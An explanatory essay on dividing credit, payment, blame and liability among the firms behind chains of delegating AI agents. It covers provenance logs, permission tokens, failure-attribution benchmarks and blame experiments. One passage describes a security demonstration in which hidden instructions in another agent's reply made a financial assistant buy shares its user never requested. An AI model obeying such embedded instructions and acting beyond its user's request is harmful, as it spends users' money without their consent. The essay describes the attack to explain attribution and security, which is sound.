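# Credit, payment and liability for the people behind chains of AI agents

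## What is a chain of AI agents, and which people stand behind it?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools or other AI agents. One AI agent can pass part of its task to another, which can pass part on again. This series of handovers is called a delegation chain, and each handover is a hop. The AI agents in a chain often belong to different people and firms. Somebody has earned credit and money if the work turns out well, or may owe compensation if it doesn't. Courts and co-authors had to work out who, and how much, long before AI.

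For example, Ana makes coffee grinders and is thinking of selling them in a second country, so she pays Ben's firm $1,000 for a market report. Ben's firm runs an AI agent that plans and writes the report but hands the data gathering to an AI agent at Chen's firm. Chen's AI agent lacks sales figures and orders a dataset from Dana's firm, where another AI agent interprets the order, selects the records that seem to fit and sends them. Two hours later Ana has her report, but she has never heard of Chen or Dana.

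Such a chain is realistic. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt lists market research among the open-ended goals that people can set an AI agent, and asks whether an agent may delegate to people or to other AI agents. In April 2025 Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets AI agents from different vendors exchange tasks. By August 2026 more than 150 organisations backed it and firms were using it in finance, supply chains and mobile phones, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an announcement by the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the standard.

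### The people at each hop

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a value chain of model developers, system providers, tooling providers, the organisation that deploys the AI agent, and end users. This description fits one organisation deploying one system, but Ana's report involves three such organisations, each with its own suppliers.

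| Role | What the person or firm does | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Sets the task and wants the result | Ana; then Ben's firm towards Chen's, and Chen's towards Dana's |
| Operator (many laws say "deployer") | Runs an AI agent and sets what it may do | The firms of Ben, Chen and Dana |
| Agent developer | Builds the agent software | Ben's own engineers; outside vendors for Chen and Dana |
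| Model developer | Trains the language model underneath | Perhaps one company behind all three AI agents |
| Tool or data supplier | Provides search, databases or other services | Dana's firm, and whoever sells it shop records |
| People hired | Do the parts that need a human | Freelancers who check shop records for Dana's firm |
| People affected | Live with the result without having taken part | Shopkeepers whose sales are in the dataset; Ana's lender |

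The same firm can appear in several rows, as Dana's does. Regulators are still adjusting the categories. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports in *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that a later version of the Singapore guidance separates platform providers from system providers or app developers. That seems sensible, since a company that rents out a toolkit for building AI agents may know very little about any particular agent its customers build.

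The model developer's row is easy to overlook. If three firms all use the same model, a weakness in it can spoil the work at every hop at once, even though the firms look like independent sources of error.

AI agents can also delegate to people, such as freelancers, and a firm may add a person to the chain to approve what the software produces. If that person has no real control over the outcome and is there mainly to take the blame, researchers call her position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

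The word "agent" has a different meaning in law, where it refers to someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American summary of this law that Kolt quotes, defines both the agent and the principal as persons. Under that definition, Ben's firm might be Ana's legal agent, depending on what they agreed, but Ben's software cannot be, because it is not a person.

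### What a handover hands over

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), defines intelligent delegation as handing over a task together with the authority to do it and the responsibility and accountability for how it comes out, with clear limits on each side's role. Splitting a job into pieces is not enough. The definition describes the kind of delegation the researchers would like to see, and they complain that existing systems mostly split tasks by rules of thumb and neglect the rest. It is still a useful checklist for any hop in a chain.

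In the hop from Ben to Chen, the task is to gather data, and the authority might be permission to spend a certain sum on datasets. Tomašev and colleagues want an AI agent that passes work on to pass only the permissions that the smaller job needs. Software cannot give Ana a refund, so an operator must bear any accountability that goes down the chain. The sender also remains accountable. In the DeepMind account, whoever accepts a task answers for all of it and cannot escape by blaming a subcontractor.

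Delegating to an AI agent is different from calling a subroutine, a block of code that does a fixed job such as sorting a list. The programmer picked the subroutine in advance and can usually find out exactly what it does with a given input. Tomašev and colleagues leave such calls aside as too simple to count as delegation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, work between AI agents differs from a single function call in who controls execution, since the remote AI agent may draw on private information and use several tools of its own, while the client needs only a stable way to assign the work and follow the result.

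Dana's hop is a borderline case. If Chen's AI agent had downloaded a fixed file at a list price, the hop would have been an ordinary purchase, little more than a tool call. But Dana's AI agent had to interpret the order and choose among records, so Dana's side had some discretion and could make mistakes that Chen's firm could not inspect.

### Four things to divide

People who ask who is "responsible" for Ana's report may be asking about recognition, money, moral responsibility or legal liability, and the answer can be different for each.

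Suppose the report is excellent, and its best part is a warning that hotels, which buy a third of all grinders in the new country, are about to change supplier. A freelancer working for Dana's firm spotted this while checking records. Ben's firm has its name on the cover and gets the recognition. It also receives the $1,000 and pays some of it to Chen's firm, which pays Dana's. The freelancer gets her usual hourly rate, and Ana does not know she exists.

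Suppose the report is badly wrong. Dana's sales manager knew that the figures were four years old and had the dates removed before selling them. Ana relies on the report, orders too much stock and loses far more than she paid for it. Much of the moral blame belongs to the sales manager, but Ana's contract is with Ben's firm, so a contract claim starts there. Tomašev and colleagues describe the usual route, in which the customer holds the firm she dealt with liable and that firm seeks recourse from its own supplier under their separate agreement. By then Dana's firm has already collected its fee, and Ben's firm has received an angry review.

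That last part is a familiar complaint in the AI industry. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of stakeholders in AI supply chains, describes organisations whose reputations suffer from problems that began elsewhere in the chain. It also mentions a case in which a firm in the middle was penalised. The US communications regulator fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for carrying, rather than making, robocalls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Biden.

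### Causing a result and being at fault for it

When many people contribute in different ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the outcome. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands.

Thompson holds that people can still be responsible. On the view restated in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017), a person is morally responsible for an outcome in so far as something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Something usually counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, which is a low bar. By this test, Dana's stale figures were a cause of the misleading report, but so was Ana's order, and nobody thinks Ana is to blame for ordering the report.

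Calling someone *the* cause, or even an important cause, requires a further judgement about what we could expect of that person. Thompson gives the example of an oil company executive whose failures contributed less to a disaster than those of the workers on the rig. If the executive neglected a duty, we may still rightly name him among the most important causes. So we have no reason to expect a person's share of the blame to match their share in causing the result.

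Ben will probably say that he didn't know. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. By that standard, Ben has no excuse if he should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, even if he didn't foresee this particular trick with the dates. Anyone who lets software buy data from strangers can expect some of it to be stale, so much depends on what checks Ben's firm had in place.

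Chen offers a different excuse, that his AI agent would have bought the same figures from a reseller if it had not bought them from Dana. Thompson thinks that if we accept this excuse from Chen, we must also accept it from the reseller, and then no one is responsible. The solution is to count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been available. Thompson observes that the excuse is more common in organisations than in private life because people in organisations are often interchangeable. Suppliers that software picks from a directory are surely even more interchangeable, so we should expect to hear the excuse often.

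Thompson admits that even after we have given every individual the right share of blame, the harm may be larger than the sum of those shares. He proposes putting named people in charge of overseeing the organisation's structure and correcting its faults, so that next time it is clear who should have acted. But this requires an organisation that can appoint them, and the firms of Ben, Chen and Dana have no common boss.

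### Why a delegation chain is harder than an office

*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a 2026 legal paper, applies the problem of many hands to systems of several AI agents. According to the paper, no user, developer or deployer has complete control over what an AI agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. This difficulty exists even with a single agent, and a chain adds to it.

Perhaps nobody chose the full set of participants. Under A2A, an AI agent has an "agent card", a published description of what it can do and how to reach it. Other AI agents can read the card and hand over tasks, in the Foundation's words, "without a human brokering the handoff". Ana chose Ben's firm, but Ben may have approved outside data services in general without picking Chen's. Quite possibly, nobody thought of Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana as a group until something went wrong.

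Ordinary subcontracting is similar in that a homeowner does not choose the roofer's tile merchant, but it differs in that the roofer does. It is unclear how often AI agents now pick complete strangers. In one of the uses the Foundation describes in most detail, an assistant on Huawei phones starts messages and calls in the app WeChat, through a connection the two companies built on purpose. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework for the ways accountability for AI fails, looks at the case where AI agents create further AI agents and the chain of accountability never becomes fixed.

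Each party can also see little of the chain. The A2A Project's *Key concepts*, the standard's own documentation, describes the remote AI agent as "opaque" to the client, which need not know about its memory, tools or inner workings. This is a sensible way to build software, but it means that Ben may not be able to see past Chen. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a firm in the middle may also not want its customer to know who its supplier is. Chen has a commercial reason to hide Dana, because Ben could go straight to Dana next time.

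*Position is Power* (2025) finds the same limited visibility on a smaller scale in system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a language model. Several companies in a supply chain can each add instructions, but each sees only its own. If the model starts to show bias against a group, none of them can tell whether the cause is its own instructions, earlier ones or the combination. Researchers call the limit of what a party can see its "accountability horizon". Provenance records, which are logs or signed statements of who asked whom to do what, can extend that horizon.

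Seeing only part of the chain also affects what people feel responsible for. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that when production is split into modules, people tend to take responsibility only for the component they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere. Ben's AI agent requested data from Chen's firm, which delivered it on time, so Chen thinks the job went well.

The hardest cases are those in which no single component is at fault. These differ from cascades, which IMDA illustrates with an AI agent that invents an inventory figure, leading other AI agents to order far too much stock or too little. A cascade can do great damage, but it has a starting point that someone can find if the records are good enough. An interaction may have no such point. Suppose that Dana's figures are fresh this time and cover everything that retailers sell, including online. Chen's AI agent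 correctly passes them on as "retail sales". Ben's AI agent finds a trade association's figure for online sales, also correct, and adds the two. Ana's report now double-counts every grinder that a retailer sold online.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that in cases like this it makes no sense to hold one member of the supply chain responsible for the whole outcome. It would leave the main responsibility with the business that uses the AI, and divide the rest according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. These four factors can implicate different parties. In the double count, they mostly implicate Ben, whose AI agent was the only one to hold both figures and could have checked whether they overlapped. If Dana's firm had known that customers regularly misread its figures and had said nothing, that knowledge would make it responsible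 for some of the harm, even though every figure it supplied was right.

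## Can anyone establish afterwards who did what?

When Ana's report turns out to be wrong, she has an invoice from Ben's firm and little else. Ben has a log of what his AI agent sent to Chen's and what came back, and Chen has a similar log for Dana. Together, these records can show who did what only if each firm wrote down enough and the others have reason to believe it.

### What a complete record would hold

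A full provenance record has an entry for every hop. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for US federal agencies, lists useful fields for each entry: who delegates to whom, which actions the delegator allows, for what purpose, under which rules and until when, plus a signature. Each entry also contains a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) of the previous entry, so altering an old entry creates a visible mismatch. The first entry must start with a human, here Ana.

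Those fields describe the request. To find out what went wrong, Ana also needs to know what came back. Suppose she let Ben's AI agent read her sales file, so that the report could compare the two countries. A complete record might then look like this:

| Hop | Request | Permission | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to Ben | Market report, to help decide whether to sell abroad | Read the sales file; spend up to $300 on data | The report and its sources |
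| Ben to Chen | Gather sales figures for the new country | Read the list of grinder models; spend up to $200 | Figures, each with source and date |
| Chen to Dana | Supply grinder sales by shop | Read the models' price range | The dataset, its dates and how Dana's AI agent chose the records |
| Dana to a freelancer | Check a batch of shop records | See that batch only | Corrections, and the warning about hotels |

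The last row matters for credit. Without it, nobody can trace the report's best finding to the woman who made it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, no number of other entries will settle whether anyone broke the rule. For example, if nobody recorded permissions, Ana can't establish whether Chen was allowed to show Dana her prices. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) therefore proposes that the system record, for every action, which rules applied, where it checked them, the result and the response.

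### How permission travels down the chain

Many online services pass permission using OAuth, the standard behind the "Allow" button that lets one app use another. When Ana clicks it, the service that stores her sales file issues Ben's AI agent a token, which acts as a temporary key. This is fine if Ben's agent does the work alone, but problems arise when it passes work on, as a developer of one proposed remedy explains in an article for O'Reilly. If Ben's agent gives Chen's AI agent the same token, Chen's agent can read everything Ben's could. If Ben's agent copies the figures into a message instead, Chen's agent needs no token, and the storage service has no record that Chen's firm saw them.

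*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run AI agents on shared keys, which make several agents look like one in the log.

An OAuth extension called token exchange improves on this. Chen's AI agent can swap its token for a new one with an "act" entry, which names the current actor and can include earlier actors nested inside it. Dana's token would then list Dana's AI agent, Chen's and Ben's, all acting for Ana. *AIP* (2026), the paper behind the remedy in the O'Reilly article, says that token exchange keeps no record of the original chain, but *HDP* (2026) and *Bounded Agents* (2026) both describe the nested entries. The standard supports nested entries, so whether the chain is recorded presumably depends on whether each server along the way uses them.

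*Bounded Agents* observes that even a perfect set of nested entries does not shrink the permission at each hop. Token exchange also becomes harder at the third hop, because it needs a server that the parties can reach. According to *AIP*, each security domain has its own server, which can't check another domain's tokens unless the two domains have arranged it beforehand. Ana's storage service may have such an arrangement with Ben's firm, but it is unlikely to have one with Dana's, and even less likely to have one with whoever sells Dana her shop records at the fourth hop.

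Signed delegations can be checked without contacting the server. Whoever holds a token adds a restriction, signs it and passes the result on. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each hop can only narrow what the previous one allowed. The party that receives the request at the end of the chain checks every signature from the last hop back to the first, and that nobody along the way has revoked permission. *HDP* keeps the entire chain in one token that a party can verify offline. This is convenient between strangers, but a firm that is offline can't learn that Ben cancelled the job a minute ago.

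A signed chain can in principle remain valid over four hops or ten, but Ana's storage service would have to accept signatures from unfamiliar firms, and those firms would all have to mean the same thing by "read the price range". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the designs as early proposals that share an intuition rather than a settled consensus. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) reported in March that no major identity provider natively supported macaroons or Biscuits, two token formats that allow this kind of narrowing.

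Wider adoption would not fix everything. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that permits reading documents and sending email but does not forbid emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

### Measuring what a log has lost

Nian and colleagues offer two measures of how much of a delegation chain a log preserves. For each action that matters, one lists everyone in the chain, from whoever carried out the action back to whoever started the job. Then:

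- attribution completeness = actions whose whole chain the log preserves ÷ all actions
- attribution chain depth = total names recovered ÷ all actions, counting back from whoever acted and stopping at the first gap

Suppose three actions matter in Ana's case and one link is missing. Chen's log doesn't show which customer the dataset was for, and Ben's log refers only to an "external data service".

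| Action | True chain | What the log preserves | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's AI agent writes the report | Ben, Ana | Ben, Ana | 2 of 2 |
| Chen's AI agent orders the dataset | Chen, Ben, Ana | Chen | 1 of 3 |
| Dana's AI agent selects the records | Dana, Chen, Ben, Ana | Dana, Chen | 2 of 4 |

One chain in three is whole, so completeness is 1/3. Depth is (2 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 1.67, compared with 3 for a perfect log.

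Some missing links matter more than others, and the measures don't always capture the difference. Without the link between Ana and Ben, completeness falls to zero, because every chain ends with Ana, and depth is 2. Without the link between Chen and Dana, completeness is 2/3 and depth is also 2. By these measures, the first loss is at least as bad as the second. But Ana could restore the first link in a minute from her invoice, while losing the second could leave her unable to find the firm that sold the stale figures.

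Both measures also require comparison with the true chain. A tester who knows that chain can use them to grade a logging system, but Ben can't calculate them for a job whose suppliers he doesn't know. A single line of names is also a poor record of failures like the double count, where two sources contributed to the error. For these failures, Nian and colleagues would try to recover the whole network of who influenced whom.

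### Who acted and what caused the result

A complete log would show that Dana's AI agent sent the figures, Chen's passed them on and Ben's put them in the report, but not which of these acts made the report wrong. To find that out, somebody has to check the figures against reality and ask what would have happened if each agent had acted differently, much as Thompson's test for a cause requires.

The agent that carries out an action may not be its cause. Kolhe describes a demonstration attack by security researchers at Unit 42, in which a financial assistant asked another AI agent for market news. The reply contained hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares that its user had not asked for. A record of who acted would identify the assistant, which had permission to trade, although the reply caused the purchase.

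There may also be several reasonable answers to the question of which steps caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 289 cases in which experts label the faulty steps from more than one perspective, because even experts can find a failure ambiguous.

### Can software find the mistake?

Reading long logs is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by systems of several AI agents. For each run, annotators marked the agent at fault and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The benchmark tests whether a language model can identify both from the log.

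The simplest way to find which agent caused a failure is to give a model the whole log at once. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.2, which named the right agent in 62.5% of runs but the right step in only 17.9%. The paper's own method first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and where it went before identifying the source of the failure. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, but a second agent overlooked a film in it, so the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the second agent as the source of the error. Overall, it found the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 52.7%.

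This is a large improvement, but Ben could fairly object to a method that identifies the wrong party in more than a quarter of cases. It also performs poorly on long jobs, finding the right step only 17.2% of the time on runs of 33 to 130 steps.

Some published scores are much higher. *Who&When Pro*, a successor benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying part of a successful run and then planting an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only the errors that turned success into failure, so the cause is known. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) located the planted error in 90.86% of the benchmark's 6,257 text runs. They then trained and tested the same method on 218 naturally occurring failures from the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). Its accuracy there was 27.06%, still higher than that of any other method they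 tried.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, help to explain the gap. They built a simple word classifier that reads each step on its own, so it can't check a step against the rest of the run. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs from one system in *Who&When Pro* and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another, apparently because planted errors have a recognisable style. The words it relied on most included "already", "so" and "now".

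Duan and colleagues' method also scores each log entry separately, and it still reached 86.75% after they masked the content words. Much of its success on planted errors therefore probably depends on style too. Xu and Gao also trained language models on the answers for one of the systems. These models scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added task-related text after the error and left the error itself unchanged.

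On long, realistic jobs, AI models usually fail to find the exact first mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models found it in 7.2% to 26.8% of software engineering runs and 22.7% to 32.3% of computer-use runs. Newer models may well do better. Allowing an error of three steps either way raised GPT-5.5's score on software engineering from 21.9% to 48.7%, so these tools can already help a human investigator see roughly where to look. For now, that seems the right use for them, because it would not be safe for Ana's refund to depend on the software's answer alone.

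Better models won't remove every obstacle. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that many commercial models do not expose their reasoning, so the real mistake may have occurred in reasoning that no log could capture. The tools also work from a record of the run, which in Ana's case is split among three firms.

### Where standards stand

Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that there was no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations. The A2A standard, which connects Ben's AI agent to Chen's, leaves decisions about permission to other protocols.

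NIST, the US standards agency, was still at an early stage. Its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on AI agent identity with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation, and an AI Agent Standards Initiative had started in February. At the IETF, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, a draft called AIMS combined existing standards into a design for identifying AI agents, but parts of its security sections were still marked "TODO".

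The designs in *HDP* and *AIP* are also IETF Internet-Drafts, but anyone can submit one, so this doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed them. The designs are not interchangeable. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes another design, explains that checking an *AIP* token requires running a program that evaluates rules at every hop, whereas checking its own tokens requires only comparing lists of permissions. If Chen's firm picks one format and Dana's picks another, each may have an excellent record that the other's software can't check.

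### What full logging costs

Recording agents' actions adds little computing time. Nian and colleagues report that their own tool, which checks each action before it happens and signs a record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. However, the tool reliably captured only the immediate actor, and it missed part of the chain above.

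Privacy is a harder problem, because a full record of Ana's job would put the freelancer's work, the shopkeepers' sales and Ana's plans into the logs of several firms. European data protection law requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need. Redaction and selective recording could help, but Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown which methods would leave enough evidence for an audit.

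A log can also expose trade secrets, such as the name of Chen's supplier, Dana. As a compromise, Chen's log could contain a sealed commitment, which is a hash of Dana's name combined with a secret random number. If a dispute arises, Chen must reveal both, so that Ben can check them against the hash and confirm that Chen did not swap in another supplier after the event. The random number stops Ben from discovering the name earlier by hashing the name of every data firm he can think of until one matches.

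The most awkward problem is that the people who keep the logs may be at fault. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that allows only additions, entries linked by hashes, and entries with digital signatures that outsiders can check. Signing a log later proves only that nobody has changed it after the signing, so it doesn't help with earlier tampering. None of the levels ensures that an entry is true. Dana's sales manager removed the dates before the figures were sold, so Dana's firm could produce a signed, unaltered log that didn't show how old the figures were.

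Leaving entries out of a log is easier than forging them. Keeping a signed copy on both sides of each hop is a good defence, because Dana's firm then can't deny a delivery unless Chen's firm also hides its receipt. If the logs are gone, the text itself may hold some evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a method, which has to be set up in advance, that hides statistical marks in the wording as each AI agent writes. With all names removed, it still attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the material to the right agent, compared with at most 4.17% for the alternatives.

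Nian and colleagues' open problems include how several firms could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the whole record. Meanwhile, Ben can refuse to pay for data that arrives without a signed receipt giving its source and date.

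## Does handing work on reduce the credit or blame a person deserves?

Suppose the firms open their logs, and everyone can see that Dana's sales manager removed the dates, Chen's AI agent bought the figures and Ben's agent put them in the report. Ben says the mistake isn't his because he never touched the figures. If the report had been excellent, he would probably have called it his firm's work, and he may be wrong in both cases.

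### What makes Ben or Ana blameworthy

Under Thompson's test, how responsible Ben and Ana each are depends on how much control they had, what they should have known and whether they had a duty to check.

Ben controlled whether to use his AI agent for paid work, whether it could buy from suppliers that nobody at his firm had vetted, and whether a person read the report before Ana did. He could not control Dana's sales manager or predict every step the agent would take. Ana had little control over the report, but she had a lot over the loss because she alone decided how many grinders to order.

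Ben didn't know that the figures were four years old, but they reached his firm without dates, and anyone who sells market reports should find that suspicious. Ana might have noticed the missing dates too, but she doesn't read sales data for a living, which is why she hired Ben's firm.

The duty to check depends on what each person took on. Ben accepted $1,000 for a report that he knew Ana would use to make a decision, and asking Chen for the dates would have taken a minute. Ana had no such duty to Ben. She may have owed it to her lender to get a second opinion before placing such a large order, which would make her partly to blame for the size of the loss but wouldn't make Ben any less to blame for the error.

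Delegating does change what Ana can blame Ben for. She can blame him for choosing, instructing or checking badly, rather than for compiling the figures badly himself. If he had asked for the dates and Dana's manager had sent forged ones, Ben would have done about as much as anyone could expect, and the manager would deserve most of the blame.

### What earns them credit

A person deserves credit only if they contributed effort, skill or good judgement to a good result. In the excellent version of the report, the freelancer who spotted the warning about hotels showed skill and care. Ben's engineers deserve some credit for an AI agent that kept the warning and put it where Ana would see it. If Ben never read the report, he deserves no personal credit for the warning, although his firm has still earned its fee. Ana deserves credit for commissioning the research and, if she calls the hotels before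 her competitors do, for acting on it.

So far, it makes little difference whether Ben delegates to people or to software. But a person he delegates to can earn the credit he gives up, while perhaps nobody earns it if he delegates to software.

### Does using AI lower credit more than blame?

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), argue that it does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

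1. A person can deserve blame for a bad result through recklessness or negligence, without intending it.
2. A person deserves credit for a good result only if they put in some effort, showed some talent or made some sacrifice.
3. Someone who uses a language model can produce good text with very little of any of these.
4. So using the model can lower the credit that the person deserves while leaving the blame as high as before.

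The first two premises are close to common sense. A driver who kills someone while texting deserves blame without having tried to cause the death, and people don't admire a lottery winner for winning. The third premise is true of only some users, so the argument shows at most that credit falls for those who did little.

The conclusion also assumes that using a model's output unchecked is still as careless as it was in 2023. Language models then made so many factual errors that anyone who published their output unread was plainly taking a risk. As models become more reliable, that risk shrinks, and for some routine work it may stop being negligent to trust them, so people who do would deserve less blame. This is only a limited defence for Ben, because Dana's figures would have been just as out of date with a better model, though the model might have flagged the missing dates.

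If the asymmetry is real, AI will produce many good results that nobody can claim as an achievement. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call these "achievement gaps" and expect them where people supervise software that does what skilled workers once did. These supervisors would answer for the errors but get little praise for the successes, so few people would probably want the job.

One reply is that choosing what to make, specifying it and checking it are achievements in themselves. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a student who dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the model only as a typist. That student surely deserves more credit than one who leaves the goals to the model. But people may specify less than they think. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), the first paper's findings suggest that AI may have little influence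 on the overall direction and more on detailed requirements and small decisions, which users do not always notice.

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses how to report AI-assisted research, considers a mathematical proof in which AI supplied a key lemma, or intermediate result. If the authors check the lemma and its role in the theorem, they can present the whole argument as verified, but the lemma remains an AI-assisted contribution. Checking the lemma therefore earns them credit for making the result reliable, but not for having the idea.

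The same distinction applies to Ben. Suppose he had told his AI agent to look for large buyers who were about to change supplier, and had then phoned two hotels to confirm the warning. He would deserve credit for asking a good question and checking the answer, while the freelancer would still deserve the credit for spotting the change. The phone calls would also have protected him from blame if the warning had been false.

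People's own accounts of what they contributed are unreliable. In the experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants were worst at remembering the source of their creative work when they had mixed their own contributions with AI's, and they were more confident than accurate. Ben could sincerely remember asking about hotels when his AI agent had suggested it. A provenance record would show the mistake, but as *When No One Owns the Judgment* points out, such a record cannot determine whether AI's contribution should reduce a person's professional credit. Other studies it describes find that people assign credit according to the type and amount of AI's contribution and whether the AI took the initiative, so a client who cares about ideas and one who cares about accuracy could reach different verdicts from the same record.

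### When nobody seems to be to blame, or the wrong person does

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because they can act in ways that neither their makers nor their operators could foresee or control. If blame requires foresight and control, nobody seems to deserve blame for the harm such actions cause.

In Porsdam Mann and colleagues' summary of the dispute, critics reply that existing moral and legal standards can trace responsibility back to the people who design and control the system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) cites Kiener's idea of "responsibility abundance", in which the difficulty is having too many candidates for blame. Ana's case looks much more like this, since a sales manager hid the dates and two firms failed to ask for them.

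A true gap in blame is still possible. Ben might test his AI agent thoroughly, confirm the dates and compare the figures with a second source, yet the agent might make a mistake that nobody had seen before. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame, as with a freak accident. Ben's firm might still owe Ana a refund, because a duty to compensate does not always depend on fault.

People can also be blamed too readily, as in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Suppose Ben paid a student to approve every report, gave her two minutes for each and showed her nothing about where the figures came from. The student had the formal power to stop Ana's report but no way of knowing that she should. Ben deserves the blame for designing a check that could not work.

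Observers may well blame the student anyway. Nyilasy and colleagues ran four experiments in which about 1,800 participants read about a serious mistake by a bank's lending team, such as discriminating against qualified applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. In one experiment, observers rated the person's responsibility at 64.10 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI system, compared with 55.08 when it was human. Participants who imagined being that person also accepted more responsibility when the teammate was AI (55.64 compared with 45.30), probably because they saw AI as less autonomous. The cases were imaginary and the researchers did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four.

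The victim can also end up with some of the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asks mock jurors to divide the fault for a harm twice, first with the AI system as an option and then without it. Suppose a juror initially gives the system 15%. On one view, the company that deployed it should absorb all 15% in the second round. The paper calls any departure from this benchmark "blame leakage". In Ana's case, leakage could leave her bearing part of a loss that the jurors first attributed to Ben's software.

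### What people do when they can delegate

The chance to delegate also affects how people behave. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when someone was hired to decide, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants could therefore keep more money without making the selfish choice themselves.

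In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured who gets the blame in such cases. The first player in a group of four could split 20 points fairly, with 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for the first two players and 1 each for the two receivers. The first player could also hand the choice to the second, who gained just as much from the unfair split and had to decide. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. In another version, the first player could hand the choice to a die instead.

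| Who chose the unfair split | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after a handover | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after a handover | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Handing the choice to a person reduced the first player's punishment by about 69%. In the die version, a direct unfair choice was punished by 4.64 points, and handing the choice to the die reduced this by only 36%. The first players seem to have anticipated that delegating would reduce their punishment, because 17% delegated when receivers could not punish anyone and 56% did when they could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

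To explain the punishments, Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring each player's responsibility as the share of the total increase in the probability of the unfair result that came from that player's move. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. Based on the choices players actually made, the chance of an unfair split was about 39% before anyone moved. A handover raised it to 40%, the share of second players who chose unfairly, and the second player's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. By this measure, the first player bears about 2% of the responsibility and the second 98%.

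The receivers had to guess these probabilities, and they were harsher on the first player, who received 25% of the punishment given to the two. That share seems fairer to me than 2%.

The first player could have guaranteed a fair split but gave up the chance. The difference matters for Ben because the formula would excuse almost anyone who hands work to a supplier of average reliability, while a duty to check would not.

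People also get less credit when they hand over a decision. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, ran the same game with rewards instead of punishments. The first player received a larger reward for choosing the fair split directly than for delegating to someone who then chose it. Delegating to another person therefore reduces both credit and blame, and much of each goes to the delegate.

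It is less clear whether software can take the blame in the same way. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found that people could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. But *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (Leib, Koebis and Soraperra, 2025) found that people who acted selfishly were seen as more responsible for what they did when they had followed AI advice than when they had followed human advice, though they were punished no differently. People who follow advice still make the decision themselves, as do people in the kind of team that Nyilasy and colleagues described. Ben delegated the decision, so the experiment by Feier and colleagues is probably the closest to his case. It suggests that he may escape some blame that he deserves.

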